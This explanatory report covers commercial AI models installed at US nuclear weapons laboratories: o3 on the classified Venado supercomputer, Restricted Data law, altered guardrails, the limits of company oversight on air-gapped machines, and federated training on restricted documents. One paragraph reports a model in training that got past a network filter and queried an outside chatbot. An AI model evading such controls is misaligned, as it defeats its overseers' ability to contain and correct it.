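# AI models at nuclear weapons laboratories, classified data and an international ban on weapons assistance

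## What the weapons laboratories do and what counts as classified nuclear data

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three government laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Since 2025, the laboratories have run commercial AI models, of the kind behind ChatGPT, on computers that hold nuclear secrets, and have begun to train models on data they cannot share outside the laboratories. Over the same period, campaigners have pressed governments for international limits on AI. One frequently proposed limit is a weapons-assistance ban, which would forbid AI systems from helping anyone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Such a ban could conflict with the laboratories' use of AI systems whose purpose is to help with nuclear weapons.

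### Weapons without tests

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, runs the three laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive itself, and Sandia engineers most of the rest of the weapon, such as the electronics that arm and fire it. The laboratories also do much work beyond warheads. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how Sandia used rockets to drive a truck full of mock weapons into a barrier, to test whether the trailer of the next weapons transporter would hold. The engineer in charge said the crash data would go into a simulation tool, which his team could then use to study many other crashes without staging them.

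Work on the warheads follows the same pattern of a few physical tests and a great deal of computing, but the laboratories gave up the most informative test, a nuclear explosion, a generation ago. By its own count, the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them in Nevada (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The last, named Divider, took place under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, it was not meant to be the last and only happened to precede a short moratorium. President George H. W. Bush signed that moratorium into law for nine months, and President Clinton extended it. Few people at the time expected the moratorium to last, as NNSA's then head recalled on the test's 30th anniversary (Hruby (2022), *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary*).

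Until then, a designer who doubted whether a weapon would work could explode one. In the mid-1990s the Clinton administration set up stockpile stewardship to replace these tests. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes the change as a move from confidence based on explosions to confidence based on validated simulation, with a high-performance computer for each laboratory. Physicists write a program that calculates how a weapon behaves from the first detonation onwards. To validate it, they simulate a device that was exploded in the past and compare the result with the measurements from that test. If the two agree well enough, the physicists have some reason to trust the program on questions they can't settle with an explosion, such as what happens when a component has aged for forty years or when a factory replaces it with a part made in a new way.

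New experiments provide further checks without a nuclear explosion. According to an article in Gizmodo, X-ray machines at Los Alamos take pictures of material as it implodes, with no plutonium core inside, and a very large laser at Livermore sets off fusion in a small target. In Nevada, according to the Physics Today history, the laboratories still conduct "subcritical" experiments, which use real plutonium but stop short of a nuclear explosion. The results go into the simulations together with data from the 1,054 old tests, according to Gizmodo. The laboratories then assess the whole arsenal every year and report to the president, as a former NNSA chief scientist explains in NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*.

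Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos, says in the laboratory's history that at the start nobody knew whether this would work, or for how long. The end of testing is also subject to politics. Late in 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing them, that it does so all the time in non-explosive ways, and that later statements from senior officials did not clear up what the president wanted. Explosions in Nevada are poor evidence of a return to nuclear testing. The one that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosives and was meant to make small nuclear explosions elsewhere easier to detect.

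The record of real nuclear explosions stopped growing in 1992, which makes it unusually valuable, but parts of it are in poor order. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that the department's archive of old weapons research includes handwritten notes, paper files and photographic film. The White House ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to join the department's computers, data and AI models in one platform, and the programme is to use AI to search the archive. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told the magazine that there was "no doubt" interesting material in it that nobody had found. A state that has never tested a weapon has no such archive to search or to train a model on.

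AI is the latest in a long line of calculating machines at the weapons laboratories. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes a contest that two physicists staged at Los Alamos in 1943, which pitted people with desk calculators against IBM punch-card machines. The two sides were level for two days, then the people tired and the machines pulled ahead. Lin likewise sees AI as "just another way of doing computers". That may be true of how the laboratories use it, but a model trained on weapons data may retain that data, which a punch-card machine did not do.

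### Restricted Data

In the United States, nuclear information is secret by default, whereas most other government secrets become secret because an official decides they should be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, and the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry lists its three parts: all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; all data on producing "special nuclear material", which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium; and all data on using that material to produce energy. Such data is restricted unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category under section 142 of the Act. Read literally, the third part covers the ordinary physics of power stations, and reactor engineering can be an open profession only because the government has released so much of this data.

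The US Code, as published by GovInfo, lets the government return information to the Restricted Data category when national security requires it, and has a special rule for weapons design. It also lets the government remove information about other countries' nuclear programmes from the category when intelligence work requires it. A laboratory's knowledge of its own warheads and an intelligence agency's knowledge of a foreign one can therefore fall under different rules, even when the physics is the same.

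The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* notes that lawyers have read the words "all data" in the category's definition to mean that atomic energy information is "born classified", even when no US agency had any part in creating it. On that reading, a private physicist who works out a weapon design from published textbooks has produced Restricted Data without seeing a secret document. A commercial model that assembles a workable design from open literature raises the same problem, because nothing in that reading requires the source to be human.

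The idea that dangerous nuclear knowledge can start outside government predates the law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that physicists around Leo Szilard withheld their own results before the state took over. One withheld paper showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

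Mark and Scher think the Act could serve as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but they identify the main legal obstacle as the American doctrine of prior restraint, which covers orders that forbid a private person to publish. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher are discussing AI research, but the doctrine presumably applies to "born classified" nuclear ideas too, so that rule might not fully hold up in court. Their evidence that nuclear secrecy has worked is less convincing. They note that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon, but also that the basic science was public and that building a bomb took infrastructure. The lack of plutonium and enriched uranium could by itself explain most of that record.

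Access also requires a security clearance. Under the Act, a person may see Restricted Data only after a background investigation and an official finding that access would not endanger national security. Private firms can get permits for some of it, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 725.6* (1976) excludes three kinds of information from the permit scheme: Top Secret information, anything on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and defence information that is not Restricted Data. An AI company therefore cannot ask for a copy of the weapons archive and train a model on it in its own data centre. The definition of Restricted Data does not settle on its face whether the weights of a model trained on the archive are themselves Restricted Data.

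### How a model can come to know a secret

Those numbers, called weights, are the constants in the very large formula that makes up a language model. The formula takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, and the model writes whole answers by repeating this step. A model often has many billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of them and a large enough computer can run the model.

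Training is the process that sets them. The computer feeds the model a passage, lets it predict the next piece and measures how far off the prediction was. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. For a weight *w*, an error *L* and a small step size *η*, the basic rule is:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (the rate at which *L* changes as *w* changes)

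After a vast number of training steps, the weights reflect patterns in the text and sometimes particular sentences and figures from it, though no one can identify the weight that stores a given fact. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further in the same way, on a smaller, selected set of data. A laboratory that fine-tunes a commercial model on old test reports therefore changes the weights the company delivered.

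Running a model, which engineers call inference, leaves its weights unchanged. The computer evaluates the formula on whatever text the user supplies, which can include documents. In a common arrangement, search software looks through a store of files, picks passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model with the question. If an engineer asks about a crack in a component and the software finds a report from 1974, the model can summarise the report, compare it with another and quote its figures. Because the weights haven't changed, the model can no longer draw on the report once the laboratory removes it from the store. If the model had been trained on the report, deleting the file afterwards would not have that effect.

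| What the laboratory does | Do the weights change? | Where the secret content is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model on secret data | Yes | In the data files, and possibly in the weights |
| Fine-tunes a finished model on secret data | Yes | In the data files, and possibly in the weights |
| Runs a finished model on a classified computer | No | In the questions, the answers and any saved logs |
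| Gives a running model secret documents to read | No | In the documents, the answers and any saved logs |

Public accounts often blur the difference between training a model on classified data and letting it read that data. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network which the NNSA laboratories share, was "running" OpenAI's o3 model. Vox later wrote that the chatbot "now has access to" some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. That would be equally true of a model with unchanged weights that reads files on request, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI's model has learned American warhead designs. The laboratory's word, "running", describes using a model, which does not by itself train it.

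### The proposed ban

A weapons-assistance ban would target what AI systems do for people who want such weapons, such as explaining a design or solving a production problem. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is probably the call for limits with the most eminent supporters. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on "red lines", meaning specific prohibitions, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

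The campaign gives examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one. One example would prohibit "the deployment of AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". According to the organisers, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was one of six dangers that came up independently at every workshop they held, though the results may not have been fully independent because they convened the workshops themselves. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) also has a section on those weapons. To enforce red lines, the campaign envisions a treaty, national laws to carry it out, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would check AI systems from any company or country.

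No AI-specific rule of this kind appears to bind any state as of late 2026. Older weapons treaties are relevant but do not mention AI. Several AI companies have adopted their own safety frameworks, which commit only those companies. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI (or "super intelligence", as US government statements now call it) and to open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) stresses that these steps include no enforcement or verification and are not arms control.

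In 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported a broader understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from their talks contains it. The laboratories' models are used for a separate activity, designing and maintaining weapons. In Sarah Scoles's Scientific American article, Lin says that nobody in the US government is proposing to let AI launch anything. The article places the Genesis Mission's nuclear work somewhere between that and checking the grammar of policy memos. Seven of the programme's 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, and one of the seven is meant to move modernised weapons from design to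 production faster.

A system built for that purpose would almost certainly "facilitate the development" of a weapon of mass destruction. The campaign argues that red lines are feasible because they are the minimum that all states, including rivals, can agree on. This is plausible for chemical and biological weapons, since the conventions against them forbid such weapons to every member. But a nuclear-armed state wants to keep AI from helping anyone else build a bomb, and has no comparable wish to deny that help to its own laboratories. A ban that exempts those laboratories would not fit the campaign's own definition of a red line as something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

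The example wording might leave a loophole, perhaps by accident. It forbids only deployment, while the campaign's example on self-replicating AI also forbids development. A state could claim that a model on a classified computer, open only to people with clearances, has never been deployed.

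## How a commercial AI model is installed on a classified supercomputer

OpenAI wrote in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) that it "has deployed advanced reasoning models" on Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers across the three laboratories. That wording would make it hard for the US government to argue that it has never deployed the best-known model at its weapons laboratories.

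When an ordinary customer asks ChatGPT a question, the question travels over the internet to computers that OpenAI controls, which run the model and send back an answer. Laboratory staff can't send secrets that way. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch*, Department of Energy guidance in 2024 was to keep classified and other nonpublic information out of prompts to commercial AI systems. For weapons scientists to use such a model on classified work, someone had to install a copy on a classified computer.

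### From the agreement to the announcement

In mid-2024 Los Alamos did not plan to install a commercial AI model on its Venado supercomputer for classified work. Venado had arrived that April, and staff told Nextgov/FCW that they would at some point "cleave off a portion" of it for classified work, but no date was set. The laboratory's existing partnership with OpenAI was meant to evaluate the company's technology and the risks of using it, and OpenAI's software was not going to run on Venado. The laboratory expected a separate machine for classified AI work that October. One manager thought it "entirely feasible" that OpenAI would play a part in classified work outside Venado.

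The plan changed within about six months. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest "o-series" models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. These are reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, specified "o1 or another o-series model" and included Microsoft in the work. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. The company also wrote about reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide, but did not mention designing or maintaining warheads.

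The fullest account of what happened next comes from Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox. In May 2025, he reported, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3, then the company's newest reasoning model. A briefcase is big enough for them, as a rough calculation shows:

storage needed = number of weights × bytes per weight

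OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief who took the weights could have run o3 without paying for it. According to Vox, Venado was still doing general scientific research at the time, so the guards were probably there to protect OpenAI's property rather than nuclear secrets.

Installing a model takes much longer than copying its files. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that an industry team had spent "the better part of a year" at Los Alamos loading its model onto Venado and making sure it would work in a secure environment. He did not name the company, but the laboratory's own announcements connect OpenAI with Venado, and the time he gave roughly fits the period between January and August 2025.

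Williams didn't explain why it took so long, but some of the work is easy to guess. The weights need software that spreads the model over many chips, feeds in each user's question and returns the answer. OpenAI normally runs that software in data centres where its engineers can watch for faults and fix them remotely. On Venado, the same software has to work on a particular set of government chips with no connection to the company.

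The order of events that summer is a little uncertain. Keating wrote that scientists first used the model for a wide range of research and that Venado moved to a secure network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced on 28 August that the machine had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Both accounts could be right if the move came early in August. NNSA (2025) gave only "o-series" in its version of the announcement, not the model's name.

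Both versions also contain the line "the plan was always to move the machine to a secure network". That is hard to reconcile with what laboratory staff told Nextgov/FCW a year earlier, which was that they planned to move part of it. The difference mattered to scientists using the machine for open research because, according to Vox, the move cut off a number of their projects.

### The machine and the people who use it

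Venado is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with Nvidia chips. Of the 3,480 superchips that Keating mentioned, 2,560 are "Grace Hopper" superchips, each of which joins a conventional processor to a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI. The other 920 have only conventional processors. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, o3 runs on the Grace Hopper superchips.

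Keating put Venado's speed at around 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ calculations a second. That figure almost certainly refers to the low-precision arithmetic that is sufficient for AI models. Venado ranked 19th in the world in August 2025 and 22nd when Keating wrote. Those rankings are based on more precise arithmetic, and a computer that reached 10 exaflops by that measure would rank first by a wide margin. The model shares Venado with other work. Keating described the computer as in effect a huge simulation machine, on which scientists test how a weapon would respond to different kinds of stress.

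Researchers at all three laboratories can use o3 on Venado by typing questions at their desktop computers, much as anyone uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it", but he did not say how many people use it. Officials did not let Keating question the model himself, so public descriptions of its behavior on Venado come from the people who run it or work with it.

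The official list of uses in August 2025 included studying how plutonium ages and making sure guardrails against biological threats work. NNSA's acting head at the time added analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities better. These uses are closer to the laboratories' weapons work than anything on OpenAI's January list.

### What is known about o3 and classified data

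There is good evidence that o3 runs on a computer used for classified work. Los Alamos, NNSA and OpenAI have all confirmed the installation, and a reporter has seen the machine in person. People with clearances can therefore give the model classified material, but this does not show that anyone has trained the model on it.

Keating's Vox article does not say that o3 was trained on nuclear test data, though one sentence could easily give that impression. A few paragraphs after describing the arrival of o3, Keating wrote that the information from more than 1,000 nuclear tests "is now training data for artificial intelligence". That may refer to models the laboratories train themselves, which include a joint prototype that learned from data at all three sites. His description of the weights also suggests that o3 did not learn from the tests, since it came to Los Alamos as a finished model that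 OpenAI had already trained.

Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, who leads the joint training project, said in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions about NNSA's work because the specialised data is inaccessible. His comment is also some indirect evidence that OpenAI had not already trained a model on that data, although he was talking about commercial and open-source models in general, not the copy on Venado. Los Alamos could in principle have fine-tuned its copy since it arrived, but it would have needed OpenAI's training software or something equivalent, and presumably OpenAI's permission. The public announcements don't mention either.

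A model on a classified network also doesn't have access to everything that is secret. Grider showed Keating a robotic library of magnetic tapes and told him that "the world's nuclear information is right in there". The laboratory keeps that data on physical media because it is too sensitive for an accessible network. For o3 to summarise a file from one of those tapes, somebody would presumably have to retrieve it and put it where the model's software could reach it.

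### Altered guardrails

Developers normally train commercial models to refuse to help with nuclear weapons. In a weapons laboratory, such refusals would often stop people from doing their jobs, because an engineer may need to ask how an ageing part might affect a warhead. Williams wrote in War on the Rocks that government laboratories had a licence to operate a commercial model with its guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". That model helped to design Aires Tide, a vehicle for flight tests.

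He gave no technical details, and several quite different changes would fit his words:

- The company could fine-tune the model on examples in which it answers questions about weapons.
- It could leave the weights alone and loosen or remove the classifiers, the smaller models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.
- It could write standing instructions, which the software puts in front of every question, to tell the model that its users have clearances and may ask about weapons.

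Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests need not put any secrets into its weights, because the examples could change its refusals without adding to its knowledge of physics. Fine-tuning can also be used to train a model on classified data, but altered guardrails are not evidence that a company or laboratory has done so. The configuration might also include new restrictions, for instance to keep material from one secret programme away from people cleared only for another.

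Williams argued that this arrangement is safe because nobody can simply order an AI to design a nuclear weapon and get something useful, and because the model's outputs on the laboratories' air-gapped computers go only to the US government. This argument is reasonable as long as the copy stays on those computers. If somebody stole a copy that the company had fine-tuned to answer weapons questions, the thief would have a more helpful model than the public one, even if it contained no classified data.

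The Pentagon has also sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The Intercept learned this through a lawsuit over government records. OpenAI has said that it is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails-off" models or models without safety training, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. Both statements can be true, since a model with safety training can still refuse very rarely. However, they concern the Pentagon's models, and there seems to be no published figure for how often the model on Venado refuses requests.

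### What the company can still control

OpenAI can't log in to Venado from its offices, so it loses most of the ways a company normally enforces its rules. Some refusals come from training, so they are in the weights and are copied with them. Classifiers are included only if somebody installs them alongside the model. In its ordinary service, a company can also monitor accounts, close the ones that break its rules and replace a model for every customer at once. On an air-gapped machine, it can do none of this without the laboratory's cooperation.

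In exchange, OpenAI got a role for its own staff. In January 2025 the company promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise the laboratories on safety. This could matter a lot, because cleared researchers can discuss projects that outside critics will never hear about. But OpenAI did not say who picks the cases for review, whether its researchers see any of the questions and answers, or what happens if they object to a use and the laboratory disagrees.

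The uses have changed since January 2025, when OpenAI wrote about reducing nuclear risk. In September 2026 Williams wrote in War on the Rocks that the Genesis Mission platform would be used to improve warhead designs, and he presented Aires Tide as a first demonstration of what AI could do for that work. If the model behind Aires Tide was OpenAI's, the company may have reviewed and approved the project. Neither side has published anything that would settle this.

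OpenAI has argued that where a model runs affects how much control the company keeps. Its agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified network, announced in early 2026, allows only cloud deployment. The company keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, can run and update classifiers, and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. Outlook Business quotes OpenAI as saying that its limits on use are "more enforceable because deployment is limited to the cloud". By the same reasoning, such limits must be less enforceable on Venado, where the laboratory has the weights on its own computer.

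The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that a model in training had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. In September 2026, OpenAI then said that it would pause most training of its most capable models, and also "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a trained model, as Venado does with o3. Tool use means letting a model operate other software, which on a broad definition would probably include searching a store of documents. This raises the question of whether the pause applied at Los Alamos.

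Neither OpenAI nor NNSA appears to have said publicly whether the pause covered the model on Venado. Going by the pause's wording, o3 was probably outside it, because by September 2026 o3 was well over a year old and no longer among OpenAI's most capable models. A newer model on Venado might have been covered. OpenAI would then have had to ask the laboratory to switch the model off or disconnect its tools, because it could not have done either itself. Whether the laboratory would have had to agree depends on a licence that neither side has published.

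The danger behind the pause would also have been smaller at Los Alamos, because a model can't query an outside chatbot from an isolated network. But an air gap doesn't stop a model from deleting files or giving wrong answers inside the network, and it delays improvements as well as orders to stop. If OpenAI finds a fault in o3 and fixes it for ordinary customers, the copy on Venado keeps the fault until somebody carries in new weights or other corrected software.

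It isn't clear how often this happens. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) again mentioned "advanced reasoning models" on Venado but did not name a version. The laboratory may still have been using o3, or it may have received newer models without an announcement. OpenAI has some influence because it can decline to supply the next model, but it can't use that threat to take back a copy the laboratory already has.

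### The classified cloud and the next supercomputers

A classified cloud is now an alternative to carrying a model's weights to a single supercomputer. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for "Secret/Restricted Data", set up with Amazon Web Services. "Secret" is the classification level below Top Secret. According to NNSA, this is the first cloud authorised to process such data across the agency's whole enterprise.

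The cloud reaches more people than Venado does. It is meant to connect the laboratories with the plants that make weapon parts, so that designers and manufacturers can work with the same tools. NNSA listed product development, simulation and data analysis among the cloud's uses and said it would house the agency's first Genesis Mission work. The cloud is a second place where a commercial model could run next to nuclear secrets, but NNSA did not name any AI model, so the announcement is not evidence that one runs there yet.

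A cloud could also change who controls an installed model. The laboratory runs Venado itself, but a cloud provider normally maintains the machines and much of the software. If NNSA agreed, a model company might be able to update its model or classifiers in the cloud, much as OpenAI says it can for the Pentagon. NNSA hasn't published terms of that kind. It also didn't disclose in its announcement where the servers are or which AWS employees can access them. These details matter because AWS now helps look after Restricted Data.

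Los Alamos is also getting two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. According to Vox, one is for weapons research and the other is for less sensitive science, which should restore some of the capacity that open research lost when Venado moved. Keating wrote that both would debut in the summer of 2026, but in July NNSA (2026) announced that only a first server would arrive that summer, for testing, and that full deployment of the two systems would follow in 2027 and 2028.

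Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both machines around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. NNSA expects the chips to support "agentic" AI as well as simulation. An agentic system plans a series of steps and carries them out with other software. For example, it might set up a simulation, read the result and decide what to try next. This is called tool use, and OpenAI paused it for its most capable models two months after NNSA's announcement.

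### Other companies' models and the Anthropic dispute

OpenAI's main rival at the laboratories has been Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2025 Livermore extended Claude to its entire staff of about 10,000. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* mentions nuclear deterrence among the fields Claude would help and lists features such as audit logs and access controls. Anthropic does not say which network Claude runs on. The announcement's reference to teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects" sounds like a claim that Claude handles secrets, but such teams could be using Claude only for unclassified work.

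By August 2025, Anthropic had spent more than a year with NNSA looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). This is evidence of preparation, but the public record for o3 is much stronger because it includes a named machine and a date.

Sandia started earlier with a more modest tool, giving its employees SandiaAI Chat in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) described it as a way to ask "sensitive unclassified questions". Sandia files the announcement under "ChatGPT", so the tool probably uses OpenAI's technology. OpenAI has also promised Codex, its programming assistant, to about 2,000 Genesis Mission researchers at national laboratories and universities.

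| Model or service | Who it is for | Network |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Researchers at the three laboratories | Classified, air-gapped |
| Claude for Enterprise | About 10,000 staff at Livermore, as of July 2025 | Not stated |
| SandiaAI Chat | Sandia employees | For sensitive but unclassified questions |
| OpenAI's Codex | About 2,000 Genesis Mission researchers, not only at the weapons laboratories | Not stated |
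| Secret/Restricted Data cloud | NNSA laboratories, plants and other sites | Classified; NNSA has named no model |

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI AI deals worth up to $200 million each, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). Those deals were for military uses, and they aren't evidence of what the weapons laboratories have installed.

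A dispute with the Pentagon put the arrangement with Anthropic at risk in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or in weapons that fire without human involvement. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore among the places affected. Livermore stood to lose Claude even though neither of Anthropic's conditions concerned designing or maintaining nuclear weapons.

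An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the wider restrictions on government use, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon has now stopped using Anthropic's products.

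The California ruling probably matters more to the laboratories, because they belong to the Department of Energy. The Washington ruling could still affect them where the Pentagon pays for their work, since it lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence contracts. The Department of Energy does not appear to have published the result of its review, and it is not publicly clear whether Livermore's staff still have access to Claude.

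The dispute also shows why a government might prefer to have its own copy of a model. If Livermore uses Claude as a service that Anthropic hosts, either side can end the service by closing the accounts. If Los Alamos fell out with OpenAI, it could lose technical support, access to the next model and perhaps the legal right to use o3, but its copy of o3 would keep running until someone at the laboratory turned it off.

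## How the laboratories train models on their own restricted data

Los Alamos has its own copy of o3, but there is no public evidence that it has been trained on the weapons archive. The three laboratories have taken models whose weights anyone can download and trained them further on their own documents. These documents are "restricted" in the ordinary sense that the laboratories can't share them freely. Some may also be Restricted Data in the legal sense, but public accounts of the project seldom make that distinction.

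### Why the laboratories want a trained model

Sandia announced the project in December 2025 in its newspaper, Sandia Lab News, where Siva Rajamanickam complained that commercial models often fall short on NNSA's questions. Si Hammond, a programme director at NNSA, said there that the agency will need to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". Retraining is necessary because a model's weights reflect only the documents that existed when training stopped, and because a laboratory that switches to a better starting model has to repeat the work on the new one.

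According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the models are for "ND applications", where "ND" presumably means nuclear deterrence. Modernising a weapon takes more than a decade, and the project is supposed to cut that time significantly.

Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, explains that the laboratories can't easily share their datasets, although the knowledge in them would be useful to all three. This limits the usefulness of having a model search the documents instead of training on them, even though searching would be cheaper. A search tool at Sandia can't retrieve a Livermore report that Sandia has no right to hold, but a model trained at Livermore might give Sandia some of the report's content without the report itself.

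This is probably the best argument for training, but it depends on why a report isn't shared. A shared model is useful when paperwork or incompatible computers keep a report at Livermore. But if the report stays there because people at Sandia have no need to know what is in it, a model that reveals its contents to them defeats the purpose of the rule. Carlson doesn't say which kind of restriction is more common.

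### How the prototype works

The laboratories named their prototype Chandler, after a city in Arizona that serves as a symbolic midpoint between them. Carlson's team started with Meta's Llama 3 models, in versions with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and later added a model from Nvidia with 30 billion. The laboratories train these models on new text in the same way as they were originally trained. Engineers call this "continued pretraining", and it is a form of fine-tuning in the broad sense.

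Each laboratory first converts its documents into text that the training software can read. Carlson lists equations, figures and references among the difficulties. The models handle only text so far, so a graph of test measurements would be lost. Sandia's initial training set contained about 150 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), very roughly the length of a thousand books.

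Each laboratory then trains a copy of the model on its own computers. Meta's Torchtitan software divides the training among many chips. It runs on both the Nvidia chips at Sandia and Los Alamos and the AMD chips in El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, so all three can train the same model.

Another program, Nvidia's NVFlare, coordinates the three sites. A small NVFlare program at each laboratory receives the current weights, submits a training job to the local supercomputer's queue, waits for it to finish and returns the changed weights over an encrypted connection. The documents stay at the laboratory. NVFlare combines the three sets of weights into one and sends the result back to the laboratories for the next round.

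The standard way to combine them is federated averaging, in which a site with more data counts for more:

new weight = sum over sites of (site's data ÷ all data) × site's weight

Suppose that one particular weight comes back as 0.30 from the first site, 0.50 from the second and 0.80 from the third, and that their data are in the ratio 1:2:1. The new weight is then:

(1/4 × 0.30) + (2/4 × 0.50) + (1/4 × 0.80) = 0.075 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.525

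A plain average would be 0.533, so the second site's larger dataset has moved the result slightly towards that site's value. NVFlare averages each of the model's billions of weights in the same way. The proportions matter for the real project because, as Carlson notes, the laboratories' data are not evenly balanced. Sandia's announcement mentions averaging but not whether a laboratory with more documents has more influence on the average.

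It may seem surprising that averaging produces a working model and not a muddle. The reason is easiest to see if every site starts from the same weight *w* and takes a single training step. Site *k* sends back *w* − *η* × *g*ₖ, where *η* is the step size and *g*ₖ is the rate at which the error on that site's data changes as the weight changes. The average of these is:

new weight = *w* − *η* × sum over sites of (site's data ÷ all data) × *g*ₖ

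The sum on the right is the rate of change of the average error over all the data, so with this simple training rule the result is exactly what one computer would have got from a single step on all the documents together. In practice, each site takes many steps between averages, and its weights drift towards values that suit its own documents. Averaging more often limits the drift but requires more network traffic and more waiting. In a test with public scientific papers, the team made two passes through the data in eight rounds, so each site went through about a quarter of its share between averages.

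The team has also changed where the averaging happens. In the programme of a September 2025 event (NVIDIA, 2025), Carlson and his Sandia colleague Chris Siefert describe "swarm learning", in which a randomly chosen laboratory does the averaging. For larger models the team now uses a central server, because averaging requires several copies of the model in memory and the laboratories' own machines for this task have little memory to spare. Carlson says one copy of the 70-billion-weight model takes about 130 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. At four bytes per weight it would take 280 gigabytes, so his figure is probably for 16-bit numbers.

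The laboratories also needed permission to exchange the results, so the executives in charge of NNSA's simulation and computing programme at the three laboratories agreed a memorandum of understanding that covers data management and the transfer of weights. Sandia's announcement doesn't give the memorandum's terms, but the laboratories' desire for a formal agreement suggests that they consider the weights sensitive.

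### What the tests have shown

Carlson has published training times for the test on public papers, which the team split evenly among the three sites.

| Model | All the papers at one site | Sandia's third only | Three sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion weights | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
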